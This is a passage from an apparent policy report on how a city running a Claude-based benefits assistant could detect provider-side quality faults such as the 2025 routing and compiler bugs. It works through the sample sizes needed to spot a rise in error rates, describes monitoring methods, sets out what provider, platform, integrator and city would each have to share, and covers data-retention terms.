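The harm also fell more unevenly than the shares suggest. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. In a benefits service, a few residents could have received poor answers throughout a conversation while everyone else saw nothing unusual.

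Anthropic began correcting the routing on 4 September but didn't finish on Bedrock until 18 September. Its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September. The page listed four affected services, all Anthropic's own, so an integrator on Bedrock that relied on it could easily have concluded that the incident didn't affect the integrator's customers.

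### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's standard benchmarks and safety tests didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach the right final answer. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to a small group first. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too much on noisy tests, whose results vary even when nothing has changed.

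The compiler bug was especially hard to track down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. A repair made in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the bug. Anthropic removed that repair because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read people's conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The rules are still good ones, and a public body would surely want its provider to have such rules.

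User reports filled part of the gap. At first they looked like ordinary complaints, but by late August they were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic investigated. Even then, it didn't immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change. Reports also helped Anthropic see how far a compiler bug extended. It had reversed the compiler change for one model on 4 September, then noticed that complaints about another model, Opus 3, were consistent with the same bug, and reversed the change there on 12 September.

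Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters. These measures address the causes it found, but its internal tests also missed the Claude Code faults the following spring, and Anthropic again credited users with identifying them. Some of its staff had been using a different version of the product from the one customers had.

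A customer with good records can contribute analysis as well as complaints. During the 2026 episode, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims but that the symptoms match closely.

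Programmers are unusually good at reporting model faults because they see the broken code fail. A city can't expect its residents to report faults as well, because most of them would notice a Thai word in an answer but not a wrong income limit.

### How long a city would take to notice

Staff could read a sample of conversations and count the mistakes. Suppose the benefits assistant already makes mistakes in 5 per cent of conversations, roughly the rate that New York's technology office claimed, and a new fault causes mistakes in another 0.8 per cent. The city wants to know whether the rise from 5 to 5.8 per cent is real or due to chance in the sampling.

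It has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. Testing at the 5 per cent level means accepting a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A power of 80 per cent means accepting a 1 in 5 chance of missing a real rise. The standard formula then gives the number of conversations, n, that staff must read from before the change, and again from after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

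Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the two choices. The numerator is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0546), or about 0.80, and the denominator is 0.008 squared, or 0.000064. Dividing them gives about 12,500.

At 100 reviews a day, the city would need 125 days to review each sample of 12,500. The routing fault stayed at the lower level for 24 days, and Anthropic corrected it on its own service within six weeks. New York's chatbot received about 2,200 questions in two months, so even if someone had read every question, reaching 12,500 would have taken nearly a year.

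The formula squares the difference, so small faults are far harder to find. If Bedrock's peak of 0.18 per cent had persisted, the city would have needed about 234,000 conversations on each side, or more than six years of reading. At 16 per cent, about 65 would have been enough. These figures understate the number of conversations needed, since they assume that every misrouted request gave a wrong answer, that reviewers make no mistakes, and that errors don't cluster in a few people's conversations.

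A city can do better than random reading in several ways:

- **Looking at one group.** If part-time workers account for a tenth of conversations and suffer all the new errors, their error rate rises from 5 to 13 per cent. About 200 of their conversations on each side would reveal that. But staff have to think of looking at part-time workers, and the more groups they check, the more false alarms they will get.
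- **Repeating the same questions.** The city could put 1,000 decided claims through the pre-screen every week and compare the results with the previous run. With a fault of 0.8 per cent, about eight claims would change from right to wrong. If none changed the other way, six would be enough to rule out chance at the 5 per cent level, and the city would see at least six about four times in five.
- **Pooling reviews.** If 25 cities using the same model on the same platform each read 100 conversations a day, they would reach 12,500 in five days. An integrator with many customers could organise this, and so could a central agency like GovTech.

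Repeating the same questions seems the most efficient method, because a computer can compare the results. Detecting the smaller Bedrock fault this way would take about 4,400 claims instead of 234,000 conversations. That estimate is optimistic, since language models don't always answer the same way twice and some claims would change in either direction by chance. The city can measure that variation by running the set twice on an unchanged system. It also has to keep running the set on a schedule, because Anthropic didn't know that anything had gone wrong on 5 August and nobody could have warned the city.

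### What each party would have to pass on

Only the provider, sometimes with the platform, can see that requests are going to the wrong servers or that a compiler is dropping words. Claude serves millions of users, so the provider also has plenty of conversations, but it doesn't know the city's benefit rules.

The city knows the right answers but has too few conversations to find a small fault quickly. It also can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model, the servers or last year's rulebook. The integrator can rule out some of these causes if it kept a record of what it sent.

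| Party | What it can see | What the others need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Changes to the model and its servers; similar faults among other customers | Dates of changes; the share affected on each platform; the identifiers of affected requests |
| Platform | Which version and servers handled a request | The same details for each customer |
| Integrator | Instructions, retrieved documents, filter results and conversations | A record behind each answer; dates of its own changes |
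| City | Correct answers, complaints, appeals and caseworkers' corrections | Confirmed errors with the right answer; decided claims for testing |

The identifiers matter because the city could not work out which residents to contact if it knew only that 0.8 per cent of requests were affected. With a list of its own affected requests, the integrator could look up those conversations and the city could reopen the claims. Advance notice of model changes would not have produced such a list, since no model changed. As with Microsoft's mailbox logs, a party that lacks the record when the fault occurs can't create it afterwards.

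Sending evidence to the provider is harder, because a city shouldn't share a resident's conversation about rent and lost work. In many cases, staff could instead replace the resident with an invented one, check that the wrong answer still appears, and send that example. This works for a consistent fault, such as misreading a table. With an intermittent fault like the compiler bug, the model might answer the invented example correctly. The time and identifier of the original request would then be more useful, and they don't reveal what the resident wrote.

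### Data terms for government customers

A provider's terms for holding government data also limit what it can investigate. In August 2025, the same month the faults began, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train on people's conversations unless they opted out, and to keep the data for five years. The Stack reported that the change didn't cover Anthropic's commercial services, including its Claude Gov service for governments, or access through Bedrock and Vertex AI.

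That exclusion is right for people who have no choice about using a public service. It also means a public body can't assume its provider will have old conversations to study when someone discovers a fault months later. The city and its integrator have to keep the evidence themselves, and their contract should specify which of them keeps it and for how long.

The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is barely enough. If the city took 125 days to detect a fault, it would have about two months to find the people affected before the fault's first logs could be deleted. Keeping logs longer would help those residents but would expose everyone's conversations to theft for longer. The city could reduce that risk by deleting the text of the conversations after six months and keeping only the request identifiers, the pre-screen results and a way to contact the claimant.
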